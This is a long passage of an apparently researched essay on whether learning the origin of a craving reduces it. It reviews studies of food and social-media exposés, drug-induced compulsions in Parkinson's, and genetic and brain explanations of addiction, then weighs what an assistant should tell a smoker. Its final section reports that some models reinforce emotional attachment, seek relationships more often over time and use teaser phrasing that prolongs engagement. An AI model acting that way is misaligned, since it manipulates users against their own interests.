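The Spanish researchers suggest two main reasons why their results differ from Bryan's. Their lesson was one 50-minute session, whereas the Texan one took 100 minutes over two days. They also relied on what students said they ate. The shorter lesson is a plausible explanation. Self-report is less convincing, because students who have just learned that snack companies manipulate them have some reason to say they eat fewer snacks, and these students didn't report eating fewer.

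Self-report can also be imprecise, so the trial might have missed a small change. The Spanish students began at about two unhealthy items a day. If the boys, 46 per cent of the sample, had cut back by 31 per cent and the girls not at all, the average would have dropped by roughly 0.3 items a day more in the exposé group than in the other. The trial found no extra drop. But the Texan figure of 31 per cent covers only the cafeteria, and boys who cut back there could have made up for it at home.

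After three months, the researchers asked what made it hard to eat less junk food. Of the 412 students who gave a usable answer, 38 per cent mentioned taste and 10 per cent mentioned something like addiction. One student knew the foods were designed to be hard to resist and gave that as the reason for not cutting down, writing that they are "made so that when you eat them, you get hooked".

### Advertisements that answer advertisements

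Dixon, Scully and colleagues (2020) also tested a brief exposé on adults in *Can counter-advertising diminish persuasive effects of conventional and pseudo-healthy unhealthy food product*. They showed 1,613 Australian parents one of two kinds of sweets advertisement or an advertisement for a toy sale. Some of those who saw a sweets advertisement then watched a cartoon about Alfie the Apple, which exposed the processed food industry's marketing tactics. All the parents then chose the snack they would be most likely to buy for their child.

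The sweets advertisements made parents more likely to choose the advertised sweets, and the cartoon weakened this effect without removing it. Parents stated their preference a few minutes later, so the outcome falls somewhere between endorsement and behaviour. The cartoon also led parents to think that processed foods contained more sugar and less fibre, so some may have changed their choice out of concern for their child's health rather than because of the industry's tactics. Nobody saw the cartoon alone, so the experiment tested whether an exposé can weaken the effect of an advertisement someone has just seen, not whether it can change a liking held for years.

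None of these exposé experiments measured felt craving. Hollett, Mills and colleagues (2026) measured it in 505 adults in *Length and Framing of Anti‐Junk Food Ads Impact Inclinations to Consume Junk*, but their advertisements warned about cancer and weren't exposés. Among participants of normal weight, craving for junk food fell after a 30-second cancer warning (effect size 0.56), but it fell more after a neutral advertisement for tyres or a pension fund (0.69). It fell most after a 15-second warning (1.12), though that warning had no reliable effect on heavier participants. Apparently people who report a craving twice within a few minutes tend to report less of it the second time, whatever they watch in between. A test of whether an exposé weakens a craving therefore needs a control group that reads or watches something irrelevant.

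### Social media

Brian Galla, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues applied the method to apps. *Values-Alignment Messaging Boosts Adolescents' Motivation to Control Social Media Use* (2021) reports two experiments with 2,733 American high school students. Some read a conventional message about the benefits of avoiding social media, some an exposé, and some neither.

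The exposé described in Galla's *Rebel With a Cause* told students that pulling down a feed to refresh it mimics a slot machine, that the pleasure of receiving likes brings people back, and that companies earn advertising money from all this. It also said that half of American teenagers feel addicted to their phones, and it presented cutting down as a way to win back independence and press companies for less addictive products.

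In both experiments, students who read the exposé were more motivated to control their use immediately afterwards than students in either of the other groups. In the second, they were still more aware of addictive design three months later. Motivation to control one's use is a fair measure of endorsement. Awareness shows that they remembered the lesson, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a lasting effect on what they want.

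There is less evidence about what teenagers did. Pittwire's *Brian Galla wants to help your teen kick their Instagram habit* says that girls who read the exposé reported spending less time on the platforms than girls who read no message did. The girls estimated their own use, and this comparison can't show that the facts about design caused the difference, since any message against social media might have had the same effect. Pittwire mentions no such reduction among boys.

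The exposé about snacks changed what boys did, while the exposé about apps worked better on girls. Galla's team had predicted the app result, reasoning that social media matters more in girls' lives. Bryan explains the snack result by girls' worries about weight. Both explanations are sensible, but they account for opposite patterns, so knowing a maker's tactics may not affect everyone the same way.

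Motivation right after a message is also a poor guide to motivation later. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer talk to 2,719 adult social media users. It drew out some people's own reasons for cutting down, gave others arguments and advice for doing so, and interviewed a comparison group neutrally about how they spent their time. Drawing out people's own reasons raised motivation by 0.52 standard deviations, and arguments and advice raised it by 0.43, but within about two weeks these gains had shrunk to 0.15 and 0.16.

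Self-reported use still fell, by 24 minutes a day after the argument and advice and by 11 or 12 minutes after the gentler conversations. The conversation that raised motivation most was not the one that cut use most. Chopra and colleagues think the advice cut use more because it focused on practical steps such as installing an app blocker. Their experiment compared ways of talking, so it can't show what facts about design contribute.

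Adults may also have little left to learn. According to *Can't Stop* (2026), users generally know that infinite scrolling prolongs their sessions and want to limit their use, but often fail. Many dismiss timers or abandon lockout apps because these tools make them feel too controlled. Ruth, for example, set her midnight limit without reading any exposé and wants to be rid of it by Wednesday.

Noticing a tactic as it happens may help more. In De Freitas's farewell experiments, noticing seemed to weaken the effect of curiosity, but none of the school studies tested this.

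### Facts about makers, or an appeal to values?

None of the school experiments isolates the effect of learning how companies design or market their products, because the students learned other things in the same lesson. They read that the companies harm small children and poor people, that older students were angry about it, and that refusing the product was an act of independence. They then wrote out their own reasons for resisting, which is itself a good way to persuade oneself.

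In Chicago Booth's *Convince teens they're rebelling and they may eat healthily*, Bryan explains that his team appealed to values teenagers already had instead of trying to make them care about something new. Teenagers wanted independence from adults and cared about social justice, so the researchers presented healthy eating as a way to live up to both. In The Daily Texan's *Psychologists harness teen rebellion to encourage healthy eating* (2016), Hinojosa similarly describes "truth" as part of a larger movement and not just a matter of individual health.

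Other researchers interpret the experiments the same way. *Using Motive‐Alignment to Enhance Environmental Education for Youth* cites Bryan's and Galla's studies as examples of an approach that shows people how a new behaviour serves goals they already have. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* emphasizes a different goal, the teenager's wish for admiration and respect. That interpretation fits the Texan cafeteria, where a boy's classmates could see what was on his tray.

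The facts about the makers may have done very little. *Promoting adolescents' pro‐environmental behavior* describes experiments in which the wording alone mattered. Adolescents who read "you might" put in more effort, and did better at sports exercises and tests, than those who read "you have to", though the messages exposed no company's tactics. A lesson that simply treated eighth graders as people who make their own choices might also have improved their lunches.

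Even where the exposés work, they would also violate the conditions of Brandt's test, because they use evaluative language and the prestige of older students. A boy who stops wanting crisps after reading one might still have wanted them if he had learned only the facts.

An experiment could separate the effect of learning how a product was designed from the effect of appealing to people's values by giving four groups different texts. The first would describe how the company behind a video app chose its features. The second would appeal to independence and fairness without mentioning the company's methods. The third would do both, and the fourth would be about something unrelated. Everyone would first read the same account of how the features affect viewing time and sleep, so that any effect of the text about the company would not come simply from teaching readers about those consequences.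 The table shows two possible results, with invented figures for how many minutes a day each group cuts from its viewing compared with the group that read the unrelated text.

| Text | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the company's choices | 3 | 1 |
| Appeal to values | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 13 | 15 |

In result A, the facts add three minutes with or without the appeal, and the appeal accounts for most of the effect. In result B, the facts and the appeal each have little effect alone but a large effect together. Result B is what one would expect if the facts matter because they reveal a threat to something the reader already cares about. The school experiments compared the full package with a nutrition lesson or with nothing, so they are consistent with both results.

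Even result B would not show whether anyone's ends had changed. To test that, the researchers could ask participants before the experiment, and again three months later, how much they value running their own lives. If the facts work by appealing to that end, they should work best on people who valued it highly at the start, and those people should value it no more afterwards. The researchers could also use phone data to record viewing and ask participants at random moments in the evening how strong their urge to watch is, because someone who has read the facts might watch less while feeling the urge as strongly as ever.

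A last test would be to offer people the same pleasure from a company that hasn't done what they object to. Someone who boycotts a chocolate company over its treatment of farmers usually still loves chocolate and buys another brand. If the Texan boys would happily have eaten crisps from a company that didn't advertise to children, they had turned against the companies that did but still liked crisps.

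## Does learning the brain cause of a craving change it?

A student who reads about a snack company's tactics can get angry at the company. Nobody designed the receptors in Ruth's brain, so learning that nicotine changed them would have to affect her in some other way. The clearest natural test comes from patients whose compulsions have a known cause that doctors can often remove.

### Compulsions that start with a prescription

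Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, to help them move. Some of them then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, probably because the drugs also act on the system that Robinson and Berridge say produces "wanting".

*Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found impulse control problems in 15.4 per cent of patients in Luxembourg who took agonists and 6.9 per cent of those who did not. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found them in 12.7 per cent of patients and 1.6 per cent of people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, but if the drugs were the cause, we would expect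 the risk to rise with the dose.

Reported rates of impulse control disorders depend heavily on how researchers ask. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found published figures for Parkinson's patients ranging from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites a long-term study in which more than half of patients on dopamine agonists had a period of impaired control within five years. It also notes that few patients mention the problem unless someone asks. This may help explain why the first report linking the drugs to these disorders appeared only in 2006, several years after the newer agonists came into use.

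### Removing the cause is not the same as learning it

In *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of 46 patients with these disorders in southern Sweden. Doctors had named the medication as the likely cause in 44 of them. They had lowered the dose for 20 patients and stopped the drug for 10, but had changed nothing for 15.

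Wolfschlag and colleagues consider it established that lowering or stopping agonists eases the compulsions, whereas adjusting levodopa, the other main Parkinson's drug, doesn't. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, fits this: it found that most of the compulsive behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped. Some of those who stopped presumably did so because of a compulsion, which, if anything, would make the benefit of stopping look smaller than it is.

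A lower dose acts on the receptors whether or not the patient knows why the doctor lowered it. An explanation can act only through what the patient believes and does. To separate the two, researchers would need patients in all four of these situations:

| | Dose unchanged | Dose cut |
|---|---|---|
| Patient doesn't know the cause | Starting point | Effect of removing the cause |
| Patient knows the cause | Effect of learning the cause | Both effects |

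Doctors usually explain the problem when they cut the dose, so nobody can tell how much of an improvement is due to the explanation. Patients who know the cause and still take the full dose would provide a better test. The Swedish questionnaire offers limited evidence about them. Of the 43 patients who answered it, 31 knew that their treatment could cause compulsions, and 24 had noticed the connection themselves. Yet on average nearly all the compulsions were more severe when they answered than before treatment began. Knowing the cause did not protect this group as a whole, but Wolfschlag and colleagues did not compare the patients who knew with those who didn't.

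The explanation is still useful, because a patient who has it can ask for a lower dose. Ruth can't use hers in the same way. She can stop taking nicotine, but if it has sensitized her, the change in her brain will remain after she quits.

### Patients who know the cause and keep the desire

For *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* (2024), Tayim, Panicker and colleagues interviewed nine Parkinson's patients in London who had developed unusually strong sexual urges. All nine attributed the change mainly to their medication, and more than half named ropinirole, a dopamine agonist.

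Even so, six of the nine said that the desires fitted their personal values. A 69-year-old woman described the change as "artificial in a way", but it also made her feel that she should have had more sex in her life. A 67-year-old man attributed his new interests to ropinirole's chemistry. He had tried to come off it a few weeks earlier, but his Parkinson's symptoms became unbearable, so he wanted to return to the old dose and accept the urges that came with it. Because he was choosing the urges together with relief from his symptoms, we can infer little about what he thought of the urges by themselves.

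These patients show that someone can know a drug produced a desire and still endorse it, as Frankfurt would expect. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because only nine of the 33 patients who had reported the problem took part, and people who were ashamed may have been more likely to stay away. Several of the nine also had reasons to object to the desire that were unrelated to its cause. One man, for example, tried to abstain only because his wife was unhappy.

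Learning the cause of a craving may reduce shame more than desire. A 44-year-old man asked a doctor about the changes in himself, got no answer, and concluded that he was a "horrible person". Tayim and colleagues found that patients who blamed themselves tended to feel bad about the behaviour, those who blamed something outside themselves felt neutral, and three who did neither were happy with it. With nine people, this evidence is only suggestive. The 44-year-old also knew that his medication made him "hyper", so a person can know the cause and still blame himself.

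Doctors had stopped or reduced the suspected drug for six of the nine patients, but all nine still reported strong urges at the interview. The clinical notes record one patient as recovered and another as less severely affected. People who had fully recovered had less reason to volunteer for a study of the problem, so these results are not a fair measure of how well stopping or reducing the drug works.

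### What brain explanations do to onlookers

Most experiments on brain explanations of addiction measure how people judge somebody else. The largest, reported in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* (Racine, Sattler and Escande, 2017), gave 2,378 Germans a text about addiction and the brain, a brain image, both or neither, then had them rate how much free will people addicted to alcohol or cocaine have. The ratings changed only when participants saw the text and image together, and only for cocaine, where they credited addicted people with less power to choose. The explanations did not change how responsible participants held addicted people. Participants' education and existing knowledge of neuroscience mattered more than the text or image.

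Rise and Halkjelsvik (2019), in *Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility*, asked about 2,000 Norwegians to rate nine addictions. People who saw an addiction as an ordinary disease held the addicted person slightly less responsible for it. Each extra point of agreement that it was a disease, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with a 0.07-point drop in responsibility, so the rating was only about 0.4 points lower at full agreement than at full disagreement. In two further studies, they asked people to accept particular descriptions of addiction or gave them different texts about it. Describing addiction as a disease or disorder again lowered the responsibility people assigned.

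People who rate someone as less responsible don't necessarily want to treat that person differently. Meurk, Carter and colleagues (2014) interviewed 1,263 Australians by telephone. Those who believed addiction is a brain disease were as likely as others to support forced treatment or prison, and as likely to feel comfortable with an addicted colleague.

If Ruth's sister read that nicotine changes the brain, she might judge Ruth a little more gently, but this research can't show whether reading it would make Ruth crave cigarettes less. Racine and colleagues note that emphasising biology doesn't reliably encourage people to seek treatment and could make them fatalistic. Testing the effect on craving would require giving the message to people with the addiction, then measuring their craving, perceived control (their belief that they can regulate their own use) and treatment-seeking. Such experiments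 are very rare. The closest evidence comes from studies of weight, in which participants can at least apply the message to themselves.

### Disease, genes and "food addiction"

*Food Addiction Beliefs Amongst the Lay Public* (Ruddock and Hardman, 2017) reviews several of these experiments. In one, people read an article saying that obesity is a disease, an article saying that it is not, or an unrelated article. Reading that obesity is a disease led participants with overweight or obesity to choose higher-calorie food, but it did not have this effect on participants of a healthy weight. The disease article seems to have affected food choices by making people less dissatisfied with their bodies. Someone might welcome that relief even if it led them to eat more.

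In another experiment, participants who read that genes cause obesity thought weight was harder to control. They also ate more in a tasting session than people who read about psychological and social causes or an unrelated topic. A third experiment found no difference in how much people ate between those who read that food addiction is real and those who read that it is a myth.

In *Believing in food addiction*, Ruddock, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) told people something false about themselves rather than making general statements. Women did two computer tasks that supposedly measured addictive tendencies towards food. The experimenters then gave each woman an invented score and a chart placing her among the highest or lowest scorers in the population. Next they gave her bowls of crisps and chocolate to taste and let her eat as much as she liked.

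In the first experiment, women with high scores ate an average of 163 calories and women with low scores ate 261. The second experiment added a group with average scores and showed that the high score had reduced eating, while the low score had not increased it. Women with high scores were more worried about their eating and stopped tasting after about four minutes, compared with about six in the other groups.

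The high score did not change how well the women thought they could control their eating or how much they intended to diet. In the first experiment, it also did not change their appetite ratings, which included a question about craving before the tasting. So the women apparently ate less chocolate without wanting it less.

The women may not have believed their scores. In the second experiment, those with high scores were much more worried than those with average scores, but not reliably more convinced that they were food addicts. Ruddock and colleagues also acknowledge that some women may have held back to prove the experimenter wrong. The participants were university staff and students, and the experiments covered a single tasting.

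Over months the effect might reverse. Surveys find that people who call themselves food addicts eat more and have more trouble restraining themselves than people who don't. Those difficulties may be why they adopted the label. Ruddock and Hardman suggest that the label could also make the problem worse, if people avoid certain foods, crave them more, eventually overeat and become more certain that they are addicted. Nobody has tested this whole sequence.

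### A gene for drinking

*Potential Perils of DIY Genetic Testing* (Salleh, 2012) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ilan Dar-Nimrod and his colleagues gave participants invented reports about their genetic susceptibility to alcoholism. Those who believed they had a gene linked to alcoholism felt worse and thought they had less control over their drinking. They intended to drink as much as before, but they were more likely to sign up for a workshop on responsible drinking.

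This is one of the few experiments to measure both perceived control and a step towards getting help, and the two moved in opposite directions. Telling people that their biology puts them at risk may discourage them but still lead them to accept help. The second effect could depend on whether someone offers help at the same time.

A reassuring test result also has risks. *The symptom discounting effect* reports an experiment in which a sham saliva test led some people to believe that they had no genetic risk of alcohol problems. They then took symptoms of such problems less seriously than before. This was a mistake, because a man who can't stop after his first drink will do the same damage to his liver and his marriage whether or not he inherited the tendency.

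True genetic results give a more useful comparison. Variants of the gene ALDH2 affect how the body processes alcohol. People with a less active version are less prone to alcohol problems, but drinking gives them a higher risk of some cancers. *ALDH2 polymorphism and alcohol-related cancers in Asians* describes an American trial with 200 students of north-east Asian descent. Researchers told those with the fully active version about their risk of dependence and those with one less active copy about their risk of cancer. According to *Electronic Feedback in College Student Drinking Prevention and Intervention*, only the students who heard about cancer had changed a month later.

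Cancer is a consequence of drinking, whereas a susceptibility to dependence is closer to an explanation of why someone might come to crave alcohol. The trial therefore suggests that learning about consequences led people to drink less. But the two groups also had different genes, and drinking may have been less pleasant for those who cut down. A Japanese study of 329 male employees, cited in *Study protocol of brief intervention using gene polymorphism information for excessive drinking*, found no overall change in drinking after the men learned their genetic results. Those with the active version of the gene tended to drink more afterwards, perhaps because they took the result as good news.

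### Beliefs about nicotine

Experiments with smokers show more directly that a belief can change a craving. In *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016) recruited 24 smokers who, like Ruth, averaged fifteen cigarettes a day. On each of four visits, the smokers arrived without having smoked since midnight, smoked one cigarette, and then played an investment game in a brain scanner. The cigarette contained either nicotine or almost none, and the researchers told the smoker which kind it was, sometimes falsely.

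| | Told it contains nicotine | Told it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Contains nicotine | Craving fell | No reliable change |
| Contains almost none | No reliable effect of what they were told | No reliable effect of what they were told |

Smokers felt relief only when they had nicotine and knew it. Activity in the insula, a brain region that tracks the state of the body, also correlated with craving only under those conditions. *Nicotine-related beliefs induce dose-dependent responses in the human brain* (2024) reports that the connection between the thalamus and a region involved in decisions varied in step with what people believed about nicotine.

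These results are compatible with Holton and Berridge's view, which is only that cravings are insulated from beliefs about what is good. Gu and colleagues changed a different belief, about whether the smokers had just had the drug. The craving caused by deprivation is also a different kind from the sudden pull of a cue. A smoker's sense of relief could depend on what she believes even if the pull she feels at the loading door doesn't.

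Nor is this origin information, since the smokers learned what was in the cigarette and not why they craved it.

### Lessons about the brain

Some clinicians want to teach patients about the neuroscience of addiction as part of treatment. *Neuroscience education for people living with addiction* (Borgland, 2024) supports the idea, but it is an editorial, not a trial.

Researchers have tested the idea more among students. In *Efficacy of a neuroscience informed psychoeducation intervention*, Rezapour, McLean and colleagues (2025) tried an app with 68 American undergraduates. Its four twenty-minute sessions cover how drugs affect attention, memory, self-control and decisions, and one session covers the difference between "wanting" and other motives. After the sessions, the students reported better concentration and less anxiety, and the researchers report less nicotine and cannabis use and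 less binge drinking.

The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure craving, and their figures for drug use are weaker than they look. They counted a student as having improved if she used less or continued not to use, then tested whether more students had improved than chance would predict. Only 11 of the 68 students had ever used nicotine. If the other 57 continued not to use it, 84 per cent of the group would count as improved even if the app had no effect. This problem affects the cannabis result less, because nearly half the students had tried cannabis.

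The app also combines facts about the brain with games and practical strategies, so even a controlled trial of the app couldn't show that the facts matter. A study of methadone patients has the same problem. *Data on self-awareness, self-determination, and self-efficacy of opioid-dependent patients receiving methadone treatment* compares 38 patients who had individual teaching sessions with 37 who did not, and reports that the sessions improved patients' confidence in their own abilities. This study did at least involve people with an addiction, but the sessions covered much more than the brain. PaidTrials' *Enhancing Addiction Treatment Through Psychoeducation* advertised a trial of the students' app for addiction treatment, with a 2026 deadline for joining.

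### Watching a craving pass

Mindfulness methods teach people that cravings pass, which they can learn without knowing the cause. In "urge surfing", a technique associated with the psychologist Alan Marlatt, a person notices where in her body she feels the urge and watches it rise and fade, without acting on it or trying to drive it away. Ruth can easily check that an urge passes by timing one at the loading door with her phone.

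It also fits the theory behind the first view, according to which a cue's pull fades soon after the cue is gone. If the method works as intended, Ruth's urges may be just as strong, but she will act on them less often. A trial would therefore have to record cravings and cigarettes smoked separately. Rezapour and colleagues found that students scored higher on a mindfulness questionnaire after using the app, but its questions are about things like rushing through activities without paying attention, not what people do when they crave something.

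### What each message moved

The table covers the experiments that gave people a message they could apply to themselves. A dash means that there is no reported result.

| Message | Felt craving | Attitude | Perceived control | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity is a disease (readers with excess weight) | – | Less dissatisfied with their bodies | – | Chose higher-calorie food |
| Genes cause obesity | – | – | Lower | Ate more |
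| You score high for food addiction | No clear change | More worried | No change | Ate less, once |
| You have a gene linked to alcoholism | – | Lower mood | Lower | More joined a workshop |
| You have no genetic risk of alcohol problems | – | Symptoms seemed less serious | – | – |
| This cigarette contains nicotine (when it did) | Fell | – | – | – |

None of these experiments measured ends or asked directly about endorsement. Worry is a poor measure of endorsement, because a woman can worry about her eating and still think chocolate is worth it. The London interviews came closest to the question, and most patients in them approved of desires they knew a drug had caused.

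Ruddock and colleagues suggest that a personal message may work better than a general one, which would explain why "you are a food addict" reduced eating while "obesity is a disease" increased it. But the report about a gene for alcoholism was also personal, and it left people feeling less in control. A better explanation may be how much control each message implies. People tend to see food addiction as partly a matter of choice, whereas a gene sounds like something they can't change.

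Even so, feeling less in control isn't always harmful. Ruddock and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told some smokers that they had little capacity for self-control and others that they had a lot. The smokers told they had little avoided tempting situations more and were less likely to smoke. In another study, people who were told the same thing drank less in a tasting session. The messages that did harm either encouraged people to think that nothing they did would matter or reassured them that they had nothing to worry about. A smoker who thinks she is weak at the loading door can leave by another exit, but she has no reason to try if she thinks her brain makes smoking inevitable.

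## What an assistant should say about a craving's origin

Ruth has asked her assistant for a shop, a setting and a price. She hasn't asked why she craves anything, so the assistant has to decide what, if anything, to add to its answer.

### Five possible responses

On Monday, the assistant could simply name a shop and its closing time. Ruth is an adult, smoking is legal, and she has known for years that nicotine is addictive, so a remark about it would probably teach her nothing. If every practical question brought a lecture, she might stop asking. Saying nothing about the craving's origin is harder to defend on Wednesday, because if the app's features keep her awake, an assistant that removes the block without comment undoes the one precaution she took against them.

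The assistant could also answer and add a sentence about the craving's origin, for instance that autoplay makes it harder to stop watching. Ruth could read this in a few seconds and might find it useful. But one sentence leaves little room to express doubt, so it easily becomes a claim that the app has made her want this. The participants in Allcott's experiment who were content with their screen time could fairly have replied that they liked what they were watching.

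The assistant might ask Ruth whether she would like the limit gone for good or only tonight, which avoids making any claim about her. She may find the question irritating, and her answer may depend on her mood at midnight.

A bolder assistant would explain the craving even when she had asked about something else. That would be intrusive if she wanted a recipe. But if she asks why she is always tired, a good answer would mention late-night videos and nicotine, which is a stimulant, as possible causes.

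The assistant could also refuse. Refusing to name a shop would achieve little, because Ruth can look at a map. Refusing is easiest to justify if she asked for it in advance. Suppose she had told the assistant in the spring not to help her lift the block after ten at night. If it declined until morning, it would be following her instructions, and she could still cancel the arrangement the next afternoon.

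The four views disagree about what the assistant should say, but none gives it a reason to refuse Ruth's requests as they stand.

| View | Cigarettes | Lifting the midnight block | Larger companion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensitized craving is a poor guide to value | Help, and explain sensitization if she takes the craving as proof that she loves smoking | Help, and ask whether she still enjoys the videos as much | Help, and ask whether she still looks forward to the conversations |
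| Her endorsement decides | Help, and ask whether she is happy to be a smoker | Ask which of her two decisions she stands by | Ask whether she approves of the habit |
| A craving is an ordinary preference | Help | Help | Help, and give the full price and terms |
| A product built for compulsive use discredits the craving | Help, and mention how companies designed cigarettes | Help, and mention autoplay and the endless feed | Help, and mention manipulative farewells if her app uses them |

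The entry about cigarette design is well supported in the United States. In 2017, under a court order, the largest tobacco companies there began publishing statements that they had intentionally designed cigarettes to make them more addictive.

People who think Ruth's craving should be judged by whether she endorses it would disagree about when the assistant should ask her. If her present endorsement counts, it should ask before giving her the facts; if her informed endorsement counts, it should ask afterward. But whoever chooses the facts influences the answer. An assistant that described the feed's design and then asked Ruth whether she really wanted more of it would be leading her, even if everything it said were true.

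The views conflict much less if the assistant asks a neutral question than if it makes a statement. Becker and Murphy could accept the question because the user's answer also expresses a preference. A critic of engineered products could accept it because it gives the user a moment to reflect, which the feed doesn't.

### What developers tell their assistants

Several rules in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models (OpenAI, 2025), bear on Ruth's requests. One is against moralising. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to begin with ethical questions. By the same reasoning, Ruth can presumably get help buying cigarettes without a lecture.

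OpenAI does leave room for objections. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to run against the user's interests but then respects the user's decision. In another example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to express concern and point to crisis help instead of naming a shop. Ruth's message on Monday contains no such sign of immediate danger.

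The rule on honesty is more demanding. By default, the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Ruth already knows about nicotine, so the assistant doesn't mislead her by not mentioning it on Monday. She may well not know that some companion apps reply to a goodbye with emotional pressure, so the rule gives the assistant more reason to mention this on Saturday.

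OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue revenue or sales as a goal. In its example, the model should tell a free-plan user with little money and modest needs that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI must then decide which time is beneficial, and Kleinberg and his colleagues showed that a company can't learn that from how long people stay.

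Another rule, which neither users nor developers can override, bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human company. The assistant can still be warm, as in OpenAI's example reply to a user who reports romantic feelings, which says the feelings are fine if they don't draw the user away from other people.

OpenAI has since revised the text, and its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should relate to teenagers. The notes also describe a March 2026 change to reduce teaser-style phrasing, such as "You'll never believe…", in one model's replies. Such phrases resemble the promise of one more thing that kept people talking longest in De Freitas's farewell experiments. Apparently a general-purpose assistant's replies had shown a mild form of the same pattern, whether or not anyone at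 OpenAI intended it.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude is closer to the view that what matters is the person's endorsement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Under this guidance, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not because they feel compelled. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

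Under the guidance, Claude should also volunteer information that it reasonably concludes the person would want. For example, a programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants to hear about the others. But Askell and colleagues also list faults to avoid, including needless warnings, lectures to people who didn't ask for ethical guidance, and condescension about their ability to make informed decisions. So Claude should consider whether Ruth would want to know where her craving comes from. This is harder to guess than whether a programmer wants to hear about bugs, which nearly all do, because smokers vary and an assistant that has just met one knows little about them.

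Some of these rules also apply to businesses that build products on Claude. These businesses can restrict what Claude talks about, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. If Ruth's companion ran on Claude, needy farewells designed to keep her talking would break Anthropic's rules. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

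### How assistants treat people who depend on them

Some people are attached to general-purpose assistants themselves. A third of the British adults in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025.

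Training may be partly responsible. Developers commonly train models on ratings people give after a short exchange. Kirk and colleagues found that such early ratings overstate how engaging people will find a warm model after a month. A developer could therefore keep adding warmth because raters like it, without learning that users tire of it and become attached to it anyway. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, acknowledges that a model's behaviour comes partly from deliberate decisions and partly from their unintended effects.

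For *INTIMA* (2025), Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite tested four models on 368 prompts modeled on messages from emotionally attached users. They based the prompts on psychological theory and what people post about their AI companions. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. Newer models generally do better on such tests, though some still imply that an AI can replace human relationships, and giving a model longer to reason doesn't reduce these failures.

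Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, with clinicians helping to define what is unhealthy. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI reported 97 per cent compliance with its desired behaviour in a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations, so the figures are good evidence that the model behaves more as the company wanted, but weaker evidence that users are better off.

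These tests all concern attachment to the chatbot itself. They don't measure how often an assistant comments on a cigarette or a video app when someone asks an ordinary practical question, or how often the person is glad it did.

### Raising the subject

Doctors often face the same problem as Ruth's assistant, since many patients who smoke or drink have come about something else. One way to raise the subject is motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed. The counsellor asks permission, asks open questions, and repeats back whatever the person says in favour of changing, on the theory that people find their own reasons more convincing than anyone else's. Before offering a fact, the counsellor asks what the person already knows, and afterwards asks what they make of it.

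This suits origin information well. If Ruth agreed to talk about her smoking, the assistant could ask when she most wants a cigarette. If she mentioned the loading door, it could tell her that places where people usually smoke can set off a craving, and ask whether that fits her experience. The assistant would be explaining something she had noticed herself, and she could reject the explanation.

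The evidence that the method helps smokers quit is weaker than its reputation suggests. Lindson, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Motivational interviewing for smoking cessation*, pooled the trials and could not establish that it worked better than no treatment, or that it added anything to other support. Longer courses did somewhat better than shorter ones, which is a reason to expect little from a single question asked by an assistant.

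Plain advice has a small but better-established effect. Stead, Buitrago and colleagues found in *Physician advice for smoking cessation* (2013) that smokers were about two-thirds more likely to quit if their doctors briefly advised them to. If two or three in every hundred would have quit without advice, this means one or two more would quit with it. Kaner, Beyer and colleagues found in *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (2018) that a short conversation about drinking reduced consumption a year later by about 20 grams of alcohol a week, or two and a half British units.

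What the doctor offers also matters. Aveyard, Begh and colleagues (2012), in *Brief opportunistic smoking cessation interventions*, compared ways of raising the subject with smokers who hadn't asked for help. Advice to quit on medical grounds produced 24 per cent more quit attempts than saying nothing. An offer of nicotine replacement produced 68 per cent more, and an offer of support from a counsellor more than doubled them. Many attempts fail, but the figures suggest that an offer of help does more for a smoker than another warning that smoking is bad for her. A fact about what nicotine does to the brain is probably closer to the warning than to the offer.

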